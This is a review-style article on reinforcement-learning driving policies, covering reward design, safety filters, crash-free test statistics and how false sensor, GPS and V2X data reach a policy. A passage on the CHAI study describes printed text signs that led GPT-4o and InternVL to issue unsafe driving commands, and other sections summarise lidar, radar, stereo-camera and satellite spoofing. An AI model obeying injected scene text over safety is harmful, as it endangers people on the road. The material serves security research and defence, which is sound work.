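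Bouton and colleagues warn that taking the minimum may be too cautious in crowds. It can also be too risky, because one car might be avoidable only by crossing quickly and another only by stopping halfway. "Go" then looks fine in each small scene, but no single way of crossing avoids both cars.

They compared their method with a time-to-collision rule and a plain DQN over 10,000 simulations of a T-junction without stop signs. In the busiest scenario, with a stream of cars and pedestrians, the plain DQN crossed about twice as fast as the rule. It also drove more aggressively, and in some of the simpler scenarios it had the most collisions. Its reward was +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, so crossing had a higher expected reward than never arriving as long as the crash probability was below 50%. The full method had no collisions because a separate check removed dangerous actions, and the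 same check prevented all collisions for the rule as well. The learned part made the full method nearly as fast as the plain DQN.

*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) splits the problem strictly into pairs, with the car and one pedestrian at a time. The car had to pass a crosswalk with a partly blocked view and up to ten pedestrians. Among policies with no collisions in 1,000 simulations, the fastest DQN trained on the whole problem took 10.70 seconds on average. The fastest policy that used the minimum of the values for each pedestrian took 9.65 seconds, and adding a second network trained to correct the combined values reduced this to 8.38 seconds. All three approaches had the same training budget, so training on the simpler problem made better use of it.

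### Later intersection policies

To make the late reward less of an obstacle, Dong and Guo (2025) trained a predictor of long-term collision risk and turned its output into a frequent reward signal for SAC. Their paper, *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, reports better safety and efficiency in simulation. Added rewards of this kind speed up learning, but Knox and colleagues caution that they can also change which policy scores best. They found such rewards in 13 of the 19 driving studies they reviewed, usually without any guarantee that the best policy would stay the same.

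*An End-to-End Collaborative Learning Approach for Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Occluded Scenarios* (2024) proposes that nearby connected cars share features extracted from their lidar data to help a car whose view is blocked. That car then has less need to creep forward, but the shared data are as hard to check as any other V2X message.

Another approach is to have the learned policy make fewer of the driving decisions. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to choose a target speed and model predictive control (MPC) to handle steering and acceleration. MPC repeatedly computes the best short trajectory from a model of the car's motion. The researchers tested this at an intersection without traffic lights in highway-env, running 1,000 episodes per method at each traffic level.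 Each table cell gives success and collision rates.

| Traffic | PPO alone | MPC alone | PPO with MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 83.4% / 5.9% | 89.4% / 10.5% | 94.8% / 5.2% |
| Moderate | 73.8% / 26.1% | 77.6% / 22.3% | 82.6% / 17.2% |
| Dense | 53.3% / 42.1% | 62.8% / 36.4% | 67.3% / 32.2% |

These collision rates are far higher than those of Isele and colleagues, partly because the other vehicles did not try to avoid crashes and some crashes were unavoidable. PPO alone also had to learn to steer, so its results are a poor measure of how well it judged gaps. When Rahmani and colleagues moved the policies to a highway merge without retraining, PPO alone left the road in every episode. The combination succeeded in every episode in light and moderate traffic, but in dense traffic it succeeded less often than MPC alone (83% against 88%), presumably because it was still choosing speeds suited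 to an intersection.

Planners without reinforcement learning remain competitive. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a planner that tests whether oncoming drivers will yield before it commits to a left turn. It had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 simulated runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a true collision rate as high as 14%.

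Most of these studies assume that the car can follow its path once it has decided to go, but models that drive directly from camera images often can't. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators, and none passed four in five turns in any simulator. In nine out of ten failed turns, the car left the road, missed the turn or stalled, without hitting another vehicle.

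### The left turn used in robustness studies

Recent studies of attacks on driving policies often use an unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. This is a reasonable hard case. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) ranks it as the most safety-demanding of 21 driving behaviours. In the traffic simulations of *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replacing left turns with straight crossings generally lowered collision rates.

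*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) use nearly the same intersection task, built in the SUMO traffic simulator. A new vehicle arrives with probability 0.5 each second. The policy controls only the car's acceleration and braking, both limited to 7.6 m/s², and the top speed is 15 m/s. At full braking, the car stops from top speed in about two seconds and 15 metres. Each episode gives the car at most 30 steps to reach the target lane.

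The observation has 26 numbers. Two are the car's own speed and heading. The other 24 give the distance, direction, speed and direction of travel of six neighbouring vehicles: the nearest one ahead, behind, and diagonally ahead and behind on each side. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} - c_t$$

where $v_t$ is the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ is 15 m/s, and $c_t$ is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise.

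At 13 m/s, a typical average speed for policies trained on this task, each step earns a reward of 0.87. Standing still for three steps to let a vehicle pass gives up 2.6. The penalty for a crash is 1, so the expected penalty can't exceed 1. On those two numbers alone, going would be better than waiting even if a crash were certain.

The policy avoids risky crossings mainly because a crash ends the episode and forfeits the remaining reward. Suppose the car reaches the intersection with 15 steps left before rewards end at step 30. Going at once gives a return of 13.0 if the car crosses safely and −0.13 if it crashes immediately. Waiting three steps and then crossing safely gives 10.4, ignoring the time spent braking and speeding up again. Going at once therefore has the higher expected return as long as the probability of a crash is below about 20%. With only five steps left, this threshold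 rises to 58% because a crash forfeits less future reward. Raising the crash penalty from 1 to 100 would lower the 20% threshold to about 2.3%.

The result is quite different if the episode ends when the car reaches its lane. The speed rewards then add up to the distance travelled, in scaled units, which is the same for a slow car as for a fast one, so waiting only postpones them. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in both studies, a three-step delay reduces their value by about 3%, and the acceptable crash probability falls to about 3%. Changing when the episode ends can thus change the tolerated risk by a factor of seven, but 3% per turn is still far too high.

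Policies trained on this reward can still drive without crashing when there is no attacker. PPO succeeded in every test episode in both studies, at an average of about 13 m/s. It hardly had to slow down, so the traffic probably left enough gaps that speed and safety seldom conflicted. A more cautious policy trained by Wei and colleagues also succeeded every time, at 11 m/s. If the agent collects rewards until the end of the 30 steps, this policy earns less than PPO, although it proved much safer once an attacker falsified the observations.

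The other algorithms gave less consistent success rates without an attack:

| Algorithm | Fan and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% |
| SAC | 100% | 89.2% |
| TD3 | 74.4% | 87.3% |

Fan and colleagues write that all three algorithms exceeded 90% without an attack, but their results table lists 74.4% for TD3. Studies also disagree about SAC. In one it solves the task, and in another it crashes in about one in nine turns. Wei and colleagues trained each method five times from different random starting points, and SAC's success rate had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so chance in training may explain much of the disagreement.

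## Keeping a learned driver safe when its inputs are true

A policy maximises its total reward, so the most direct way to make it safer is to increase the penalty for crashing. Knox and colleagues used nine published driving reward functions to compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine scored the crashed trip higher.

Raising the penalty can keep the policy from learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes almost every time it moves, so under a very large penalty its best option is to stand still, and then it gets no practice. Among the baselines in *DriveMind* (2025), PPO settled at near-zero speed when the reward included no positive term for driving, and SAC often drove too conservatively when large safety penalties dominated. The likely mechanism, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*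 (2025), is that when penalties are much more common than rewards early in training, the value estimates become too low and the policy learns to avoid actions such as accelerating. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

The penalty can also depend on how bad the crash is. Sisask and colleagues set the penalty for hitting another vehicle to $C(1+0.1v)$, where $v$ is the car's speed in m/s and $C$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $C = 0.5$, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 1.0, twice the penalty at almost zero speed. Driving along the lane earned at most 0.00025 per time step, so that crash cancels the reward from at least 4,000 steps of good driving. In the left-turn task of the robustness studies, a crash cancels the reward from little more than one step.

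A penalty at the moment of impact comes too late to help much, because the driver usually made the mistake seconds earlier. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, instead penalised an action as soon as braking to a standstill could no longer keep the vehicles safe. They trained ten policies with this reward and ten with a common one based on time to collision. The simulations used maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, and the policies trained on only one of them. On that map, the early penalty led to 0.05 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.86 for the common reward, and nearly as many vehicles reached their exits. On the unfamiliar map the rates were 0.59 and 1.27, so even policies trained with the early penalty crashed about every 1.7 km.

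### Setting a limit instead of a price

A designer who cares about the crash rate can specify it directly. *Constrained training* looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $J_r$, among those whose expected cost, $J_c$, stays below a limit $d$. If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a crash ends the episode, then $J_c$ is simply the probability of crashing in an episode (ignoring discounting). The usual method combines the two in one expression, the Lagrangian:

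$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\lambda$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, works as a crash penalty that training adjusts. The program alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to increase $L$, and then it changes the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is one crash per 100 episodes, the step size $\alpha$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is currently 2. If the policy crashes in 5% of episodes, $\lambda$ rises by $10 \times 0.04$ to 2.4, and the penalty for crashing increases. If the crash rate later falls to 0.5%, $\lambda$ drops by 0.05, and speed counts for slightly more relative to safety. Because these updates adjust the penalty, nobody has to work out in advance which value corresponds to a 1% crash rate.

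The method also works with several limits at once. *CRLLK* (2025) used one multiplier for drifting from the lane centre and another for collisions. It was tested in simulation and in the real world, and reports longer travel distances and better reliability than traditional approaches.

Because $J_c$ is an average, a policy that always crashes when a lorry hides the oncoming lane, but never otherwise, meets a 1% limit if such lorries appear in 1% of episodes. A single multiplier cannot prevent this, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because it responds only to $J_c$. One remedy is a multiplier that varies with the state, $\lambda(s)$, which can penalise crashes more heavily in situations where the policy is dangerous. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) sets out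 both the single and the state-dependent multiplier. Training must still get $\lambda(s)$ right in rare situations, where there are few examples to learn from.

It is hard to say how much constrained training helps on the left-turn task, because PPO and SAC already drove it without a crash when Fan and colleagues tested them without an attack. A constrained version of SAC did the same. (Under strong attacks, all three crashed in most episodes.)

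### Checking each action before the car carries it out

A *safety filter* leaves the policy as it is and checks every action it proposes. Suppose a car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 20 m/s, 32 metres apart. Once per second, the policy chooses whether to accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or slow down at 2 m/s². The filter works with a worst case in which the leader starts braking at 8 m/s² immediately, while the car carries out the chosen action for a full second and only then brakes, at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, the present gap must be at least

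$$d_{\min} = v + \frac{a}{2} + \frac{(v+a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its acceleration during the first second and $b$ its braking, and $v_f$ and $b_f$ are the leader's speed and braking. The leader needs 25 metres to stop.

| Proposed action | Car's stopping distance | Gap needed | Result at 32 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 61.3 m | 36.3 m | blocked |
| Hold speed | 53.3 m | 28.3 m | allowed |
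| Slow down | 46.0 m | 21.0 m | allowed |

Filters differ in how they handle a blocked action. Some *mask* it, so that a DQN takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. Others *replace* it with a fixed fallback such as full braking. For a continuous command, a filter can *project* it to the nearest safe value, which in this example means accelerating at 0.94 m/s² instead of 2 m/s².

He, Huang and Lv (2023), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a mask on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an Intel model whose similar formula also accounts for the time braking force takes to build up. The mask removes "speed up" if the gap ahead is too short, and "slow down" if the vehicle behind is too close. It also removes a lane change if a vehicle in the target lane is too close, and the required gap there is larger because it may shrink during the manoeuvre. With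 vehicles too close ahead, behind and on both sides, the car can only hold its speed, and it will hit the vehicle ahead if that vehicle brakes hard. The mask in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* has the same weakness.

Some filters contain learned parts. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a "safety layer" that projects actions using a learned estimate of how each action affects the cost, so the layer is only as reliable as that estimate.

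### Gains and costs

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* compares all three measures in the CARLA simulator, at speeds up to 10 m/s. The filter it uses is the formal check from the 2018 lane-change study by Mirchevska and colleagues, which tests actions in order of Q-value until one passes. The table gives the share of test episodes without a collision. In the last three rows, vehicles in the next lane sometimes forced their way into the car's lane.

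| Task | DQN with crash penalty | Constrained DQN | DQN with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% |
| Two-lane road, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 48.7% | 89.7% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% |

The filter has the best result in every row. Constrained training produces a huge gain on the two-lane road but a large loss when merging. The plain DQN, at 8.6%, looks badly tuned, because other studies have trained DQNs to drive in simulated highway traffic with few or no crashes. The gain on the two-lane road is therefore probably exaggerated. With the filter, there were also no collisions during training on the two-lane road, whereas the plain DQN crashed in every training episode there.

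Xu and colleagues tested filters on policies whose training they had deliberately stopped early. Without a filter, these policies caused 1.39 collisions per kilometre. Several of the filters used control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, may shrink. Filters that looked only one step ahead still allowed between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per kilometre, because they could let a vehicle into a position from which no braking or steering would satisfy the rule. Filters that followed a braking manoeuvre through to a standstill, as the stopping-distance check above does, had no collisions. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested an earlier filter on an undertrained policy in four scenarios. The policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions per 30-second run without the filter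 and had none with it.

These results make a strong case for filters, which made bad policies safe without anyone having to understand or trust the network. An engineer can read a filter's rule, and the rule applies equally on roads where the policy never trained. Xu and colleagues' filter took 12.6 milliseconds per decision, well within the 100 available.

Preventing collisions can require only a small loss of speed. In moderate traffic without an attack, the masked policy of He and colleagues averaged 31.2 m/s with no collisions. A similarly robust policy without the mask averaged 32.3 m/s, with about 0.7 collisions in every ten test drives. In Xu and colleagues' tests, filtering raised the number of vehicles reaching their exits from 0.87 to 1.20 per second, because crashed vehicles never arrive. Their most cautious setting lowered this to 1.02 without improving safety, since there were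 already no collisions.

A filter can also hide a bad policy, because if it always corrects unsafe actions, training doesn't teach the policy to stop proposing them. Xu and colleagues therefore added a small penalty for each correction during further training. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) similarly combines a safety term in the reward with a mask on lane changes.

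The more serious objection is that a filter needs a model of what other drivers might do. If the stopping-distance filter had assumed that the leader could brake at no more than 6 m/s², it would have required a gap of 28 metres for speeding up, and so would have allowed the car to speed up at 32 metres. Assuming the worst about other drivers is safer, but it can leave the car unable to merge in dense traffic. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) compares the car's planned path with the predicted paths of surrounding vehicles. This should be less restrictive, but it fails if a prediction is wrong.

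The forced lane changes in the table cut the filter's collision-free rate on the two-lane road from 100% to 38.0%, no better than constrained training. An extended version of the filter, which among other changes treated a vehicle close to the lane line as being in both lanes, reached 87.5%.

### The same filter with a false gap

Suppose an attacker adds 5 metres to the measured gap in the worked example, which is the error that $\epsilon = 0.05$ allows in the scaled units of the highway example. The policy proposes to speed up. The filter receives a gap of 37 metres, computes that 36.3 metres is enough, and approves the acceleration.

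The true gap is still 32 metres. If the leader brakes hard, the car needs 4.3 metres more than it has, and it hits the leader at about 7 m/s (26 km/h). Adding 1 m/s to the leader's reported speed would lower the computed requirement by another 2.6 metres. The filter correctly applied the same formula as before. It protects against the network's errors, but it can't protect against an error in an input it shares with the network unless it has its own sensor.

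An attacker can also subtract 5 metres from the reported gap, reducing it to 27 metres, at which the filter blocks everything except slowing down. The policy might have ignored such a small change, but the filter has to act on it, so a filter can make it easier to force a car to brake for no reason.

The guarantees in the literature also depend on true inputs, and some papers state this explicitly. Xu et al. assume that all vehicles cooperate and share their states over reliable, delay-free V2X links. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from the simulator. He et al. report no highway collisions even when a learned adversary falsified the policy's observations, but we can learn little about the mask from such a result unless the mask received the same false observations.

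### What a crash-free test can show

Suppose a policy completes 200 independent test episodes without a crash. If its true crash rate is $p$ per episode, the probability of this happening is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

so at 95% confidence, the true crash rate could still be as high as 1.5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after $n$ crash-free episodes is $3/n$. This applies to each of the perfect scores that Fan and colleagues recorded over 200 left turns. A driver with a 1.5% crash rate who made two such turns a day would crash about once a month.

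Human drivers are far better than that. In the estimates that Knox and colleagues plot, US drivers aged 50 to 60 cover hundreds of thousands of kilometres per police-reported collision. To show that a car crashes less than once in 500,000 km would take about 1.5 million km without a crash. The 200 left turns cover at most about 80 km, if each step lasts a second. Xu and colleagues compared their filtered policies with recorded roundabout traffic, in which 1,264 vehicles covered 115 km. The policies had no collisions and a 14% shorter median travel time, but on the count alone, one collision every 38 km would still be possible. (Their mathematical guarantee is much better evidence, as long as its assumptions hold.)

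Simulators can easily produce 1.5 million km of driving, but the result would describe simulated traffic. In the comparison of rewards by Xu and colleagues, moving the safest policies to a different map in the same simulator raised their collision rate twelvefold, and the change from a simulator to a real road is presumably larger. Simulation is better suited to comparing methods under identical conditions and to finding failures, since a single crash in a realistic scenario disproves a claim of safety, whatever the sample size.

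Only driving on real roads can settle the absolute rate, and for deaths that takes a very long time. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so showing a lower rate would take about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026.

### How developers use reinforcement learning

Waymo uses reinforcement learning as one stage of training. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving model practises in a simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties for its actions. Waymo also trains it on improved versions of poor driving recorded on the road. Waymo then uses its largest models to train smaller ones that can run in the car, a process called distillation. A separate onboard validation layer checks the planned path before the car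 follows it.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes its validation layer as a "hard backstop" that checks each path against physical limits and traffic law. The layer is therefore a safety filter, but it is itself AI-based and uses techniques like reinforcement learning, so the argument that a filter requires no trust in a network applies only in part. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This result reflects the whole system, including its lidar, maps and validation layer, and does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

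The carmaker Rivian similarly trains a large driving model offline and then distils it into the vehicle, its chief executive told Fortune (2025). Rivian says reinforcement learning helps pass better driving strategies on to the on-board models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to an NVIDIA research model after its main training and demonstrates the model in a real vehicle.

None of the three describes a car whose controller learned to drive by reinforcement learning alone. The closest case on public roads is the Interstate 24 experiment, where the policy could only adjust the settings of an ordinary cruise control. Reinforcement learning can also train the other drivers in a simulator, as in the research on self-play. Waymo says its simulated traffic reacts to the car, but it does not say whether it used reinforcement learning to train that traffic. Other developers may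 work differently.

Waymo's two accounts omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the safety of the learned part, including the reward, the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, how often the validation layer rejects a path, and whether that layer has its own sensor data. In the 2025 account, the layer appears to share at least some inputs with the driving model, since the model that generates the paths also produces the list of detected objects and other signals used to validate them. A missing or misplaced object in that list could then cause errors in both the model and the layer.

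## How false data reaches the driving policy

Data about a vehicle ahead pass through several programs before becoming a row in the policy's observation. Detection software finds the vehicle in the sensor data, and a tracker links the detections over time and estimates the vehicle's speed. Positioning software locates the policy's own car, and V2X messages may add other vehicles. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. An attacker outside the car needs no access to its computers but has little control over the values that reach the policy, while one inside the car's network can set those values exactly.

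### Cameras

An attacker can mislead a camera just by placing something in its view. The vision system may then miss an object, misplace a lane line or misread a sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. For a policy whose inputs are positions and speeds, an error in the distance to another vehicle matters more than a misread sign.

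Some vehicles measure distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears shifted between the two images, and the distance follows from

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $d$ is the shift in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $f$ the focal length in pixels. Suppose $fB$ is 300 and the back of the car ahead is shifted by 30 pixels, which puts it 10 metres away. To find that shift, the software has to match each point in one image with the same point in the other. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match about equally well, and they correspond to 15 and 7.5 metres. In the scaled units of the highway example, those errors are 0.05 and −0.025, so both fit within a perturbation bound of 0.05.

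The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. They found it in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving scenario, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was, enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. An ordinary striped fence can cause the same error. The researchers ran simulations and trials with a real vehicle at a closed test facility. The September announcement shows that the effect exists, but it gives no success rates or distance errors, so it doesn't show how reliable the effect is.

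A repeated pattern alone does not always distort the depth estimate. In one example from *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) optimised a texture to cover a whole object, so that the object blended into the background in the depth estimate. It tested the texture in simulation and on real stereo images. In a full perception system, the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

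Misleading signs threaten a different kind of driving system, the vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put short written instructions into the scene and optimised their wording and colours to work across many images. The attacker could not touch the vehicle or inspect the model, but could query the model beforehand and knew its task.

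They first tested on recorded driving images that the optimisation had not used. They then printed the signs and used a small robot car with a second robot in its path, so that the correct command was to stop. The table gives the share of cases in which the model issued the command the attacker wanted.

| Model and test | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, driving images | 2.1% | 81.9% |
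| InternVL, driving images | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, robot, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o, robot, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| InternVL, robot, sign on the obstacle | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| InternVL, robot, sign to one side | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Even without a sign, InternVL gave the attacker's command on a third of the driving images, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The sign had a much larger effect on GPT-4o. In one answer, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but told the robot to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

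Neither the Florida team nor Burbano and colleagues tested a DQN or a similar decision policy. The Florida pattern could plausibly reach such a policy as a false gap. A policy that receives only positions and speeds has no input for text, so a written sign could not affect it directly.

### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and a false pulse that arrives at the right moment registers as a point in space. The attacker needs a line of sight to the sensor, for example from the roadside or another car. False points can mask a real vehicle or, if there are enough of them, create a phantom one. The phantom then appears in the highway table as a row with a false position and speed.

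Creating a false obstacle by injecting LiDAR points is difficult. In the indoor tests of *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), points injected without tailoring them to the detection software never produced an obstacle in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. A real vehicle about 7 metres away returned many more points than the attack injected, spread over a much wider angle. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) aimed to create a phantom vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead and tested the false signals on a real sensor. The evidence on driving came from Apollo's simulator, where such a phantom makes a fast-moving car brake hard.

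In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a common title for security reviews), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 121 papers on sensor attacks. They found that faking an object less than 5 metres away remains difficult against modern lidars, some of which vary the timing of their pulses. A fake object further away may still make the car brake if it appears to move consistently over several frames, because prediction software can then forecast a collision.

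Radar attacks also work from a distance, by imitating the sensor's own signal. They can falsify a vehicle's presence, distance and direction, as well as its speed, which radar measures directly. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a test on a real vehicle in which false radar signals caused the driving system to register obstacles that were not there while it controlled the steering, throttle and brakes.

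Most automated cars combine several sensors, so camera data may contradict a phantom object in the lidar data. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues counted, researchers had tested only four against combined sensors, so it is hard to say how many of the others would work on a car with all its sensors running. Combining sensors does not guarantee protection. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) simulated a coordinated attack on camera and lidar that produced a phantom object the combined system accepted. Most tests in the 48 studies they reviewed used recorded data or simulators, and only a subset used physical trials.

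### Satellite positioning

An attacker within radio range can imitate the signals of positioning satellites and gradually shift a car's calculated position away from its true one. The car's radar and cameras still measure distances to other vehicles correctly, but distances calculated from V2X positions become wrong.

An attacker can falsify several inputs at once with a false satellite signal, without altering any V2X messages. Suppose the car is 100 metres along a road and the vehicle ahead correctly reports that it is at 130 metres. If the false signal puts the car at 97 metres, the calculated gap is 33 metres instead of 30. The same error adds 3 metres to every other V2X-derived gap to a vehicle ahead and subtracts 3 metres from every V2X-derived gap to a vehicle behind.

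According to Zhang and colleagues, such attacks are usually accurate only to within metres, and cars reduce their effect by combining satellite data with motion sensors, lidar and cameras. One attack in their review was timed for moments when the satellite reading could override the other sensors, and it shifted the estimated position far enough to take a car off the road. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) instead distorted the position estimate with false lidar points, which mislead software that locates the car from lidar scans.

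Small errors can matter too. Zhang and colleagues added less than a metre of error to a car's own position in recorded driving data. In one case, the prediction software forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

### Inside the car

Falsifying data on the in-vehicle network requires either physical access or a security flaw in one of the car's computers. An attacker who reaches the network may be able to alter the messages between perception and planning, and so change any number in the observation by any amount. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee on a public road, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. They sent commands to the car's systems rather than falsifying a policy's inputs, but they had reached the network an attacker would use to falsify them.

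Few studies of attacks on driving AI rely on compromised software or training. In the studies from 2017 to 2021 that Shen and colleagues reviewed, only six attacks, or 11%, did so.

In *Resilience Analysis of Deep Q-Learning Algorithms in Driving Simulations Against Cyberattacks* (2022), Aikins, Jagtap and Gao gave false data to a DQN they had trained in CARLA to choose among six combinations of steering, throttle and braking. The DQN received lidar data and camera images in which colours marked the road and other objects. The researchers replaced one or both inputs with earlier recordings, as an attacker with access to the data stream could.

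With false camera images, the car drove according to the recording. If the recording showed a straight road, it went straight, and most collisions were head-on. False lidar data alone barely lowered the reward, probably because the policy had never learned to make much use of the lidar, an explanation Aikins and colleagues also give. The small effect is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a policy that ignores the lidar also gets no protection from it.

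Missing data did less harm than false data. When all the inputs were cut off, the car mostly braked. When they were cut off half the time, it drove very slowly and often completed every episode without crashing.

### V2X messages and what a signature proves

If a car accepts unsigned V2X messages, anyone with a suitable transmitter can send it a false speed or position, or report a vehicle that does not exist. Digital signatures are meant to prevent this. The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. A certificate from a trusted authority ties that public key to an authorised sender. If someone changes even one digit of the message in transit, the check fails.

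Now suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s but its software reports 21. The car signs "21", the message arrives intact and the check succeeds. The calculation uses only the message and the keys, and the car's actual speed does not appear in it anywhere. The signature proves who sent the number, and that nobody changed it afterwards. It can't prove that the number is true. (Even the "who" is limited in practice. To protect drivers' privacy, certificates often use changing pseudonyms, so a receiver learns that the sender is authorised but not which car it is.)

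A false message with a valid signature can come from an owner who has tampered with the car, from malicious software, or from a stolen key. It can also come from a car that nobody has tampered with. If an attacker feeds the car false satellite signals, it will sign the wrong position and send it to every receiver nearby.

Signatures are still useful because they exclude attackers without a valid key and let the authority revoke the certificates of a sender caught lying. But the false speed report in the car-following example would do the same harm with a valid signature. Detecting the lie requires comparing the message with another source, such as the receiver's own radar.

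### Old readings

A reading that was accurate when taken can mislead the policy once it is out of date. If a vehicle is approaching at 15 m/s, a one-second-old position is wrong by 15 metres. In the highway example's units this is 0.15, three times the bound of 0.05. Neither the highway table nor the 26-number observation in the left-turn task includes the age of a reading, so the policy treats an old position as a current one.

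An attacker inside the network can hold messages back. An attacker outside it can present a scene that takes the detection software unusually long to process, or use false satellite signals to shift the car's clock. Someone can also record a V2X message and send it again later, and its signature will still be valid. The receiver can reject the copy if the signed message includes the time it was sent and the receiver's own clock is right.

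Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data in a recorded drive by one second while leaving the camera images current. The detection system, which combines both sensors, misplaced some vehicles and missed one that was only 10 metres ahead. They note that attacks on processing time have sometimes caused delays of more than 8 seconds. Their test covered only perception, and no driving policy acted on the result.

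### Two literatures that rarely meet

Studies of sensor attacks usually stop once the perception software makes a mistake. Shen and colleagues found that 74.6% of the works they reviewed tested only the component under attack. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, only 7.4% tested the effect on the whole driving system. None of the reviewed works targeted prediction or planning, but a later review by Zhang and colleagues includes attacks on both.

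An attack tested only on perception can look more dangerous than it is, because later software compensates for many errors. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack that succeeds up to 98% of the time against a camera detector may still fail to affect the tracker. They also simulated attacks on stop signs under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results for the detector often contradicted those for the car. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three earlier attacks on four detectors within a driving system and identified limitations that kept the attacks from strongly affecting driving.

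Studies of driving policies usually let the attacker write directly into the observation. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this impractical because it requires access to the car's perception modules. In the left-turn task, changing all 26 numbers would mean falsifying the car's own speed and heading as well as the readings for six other vehicles, while a pattern on the back of one car affects only the readings for that car.

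The numbers in a real observation also depend on each other. If a false depth estimate cuts a gap from 10 to 7.5 metres in a tenth of a second, the implied closing speed is 25 m/s. A tracker might discard the jump as implausible, or it might pass on a false speed along with the false gap. A perturbation bound that lets each number vary independently does not account for either possibility.

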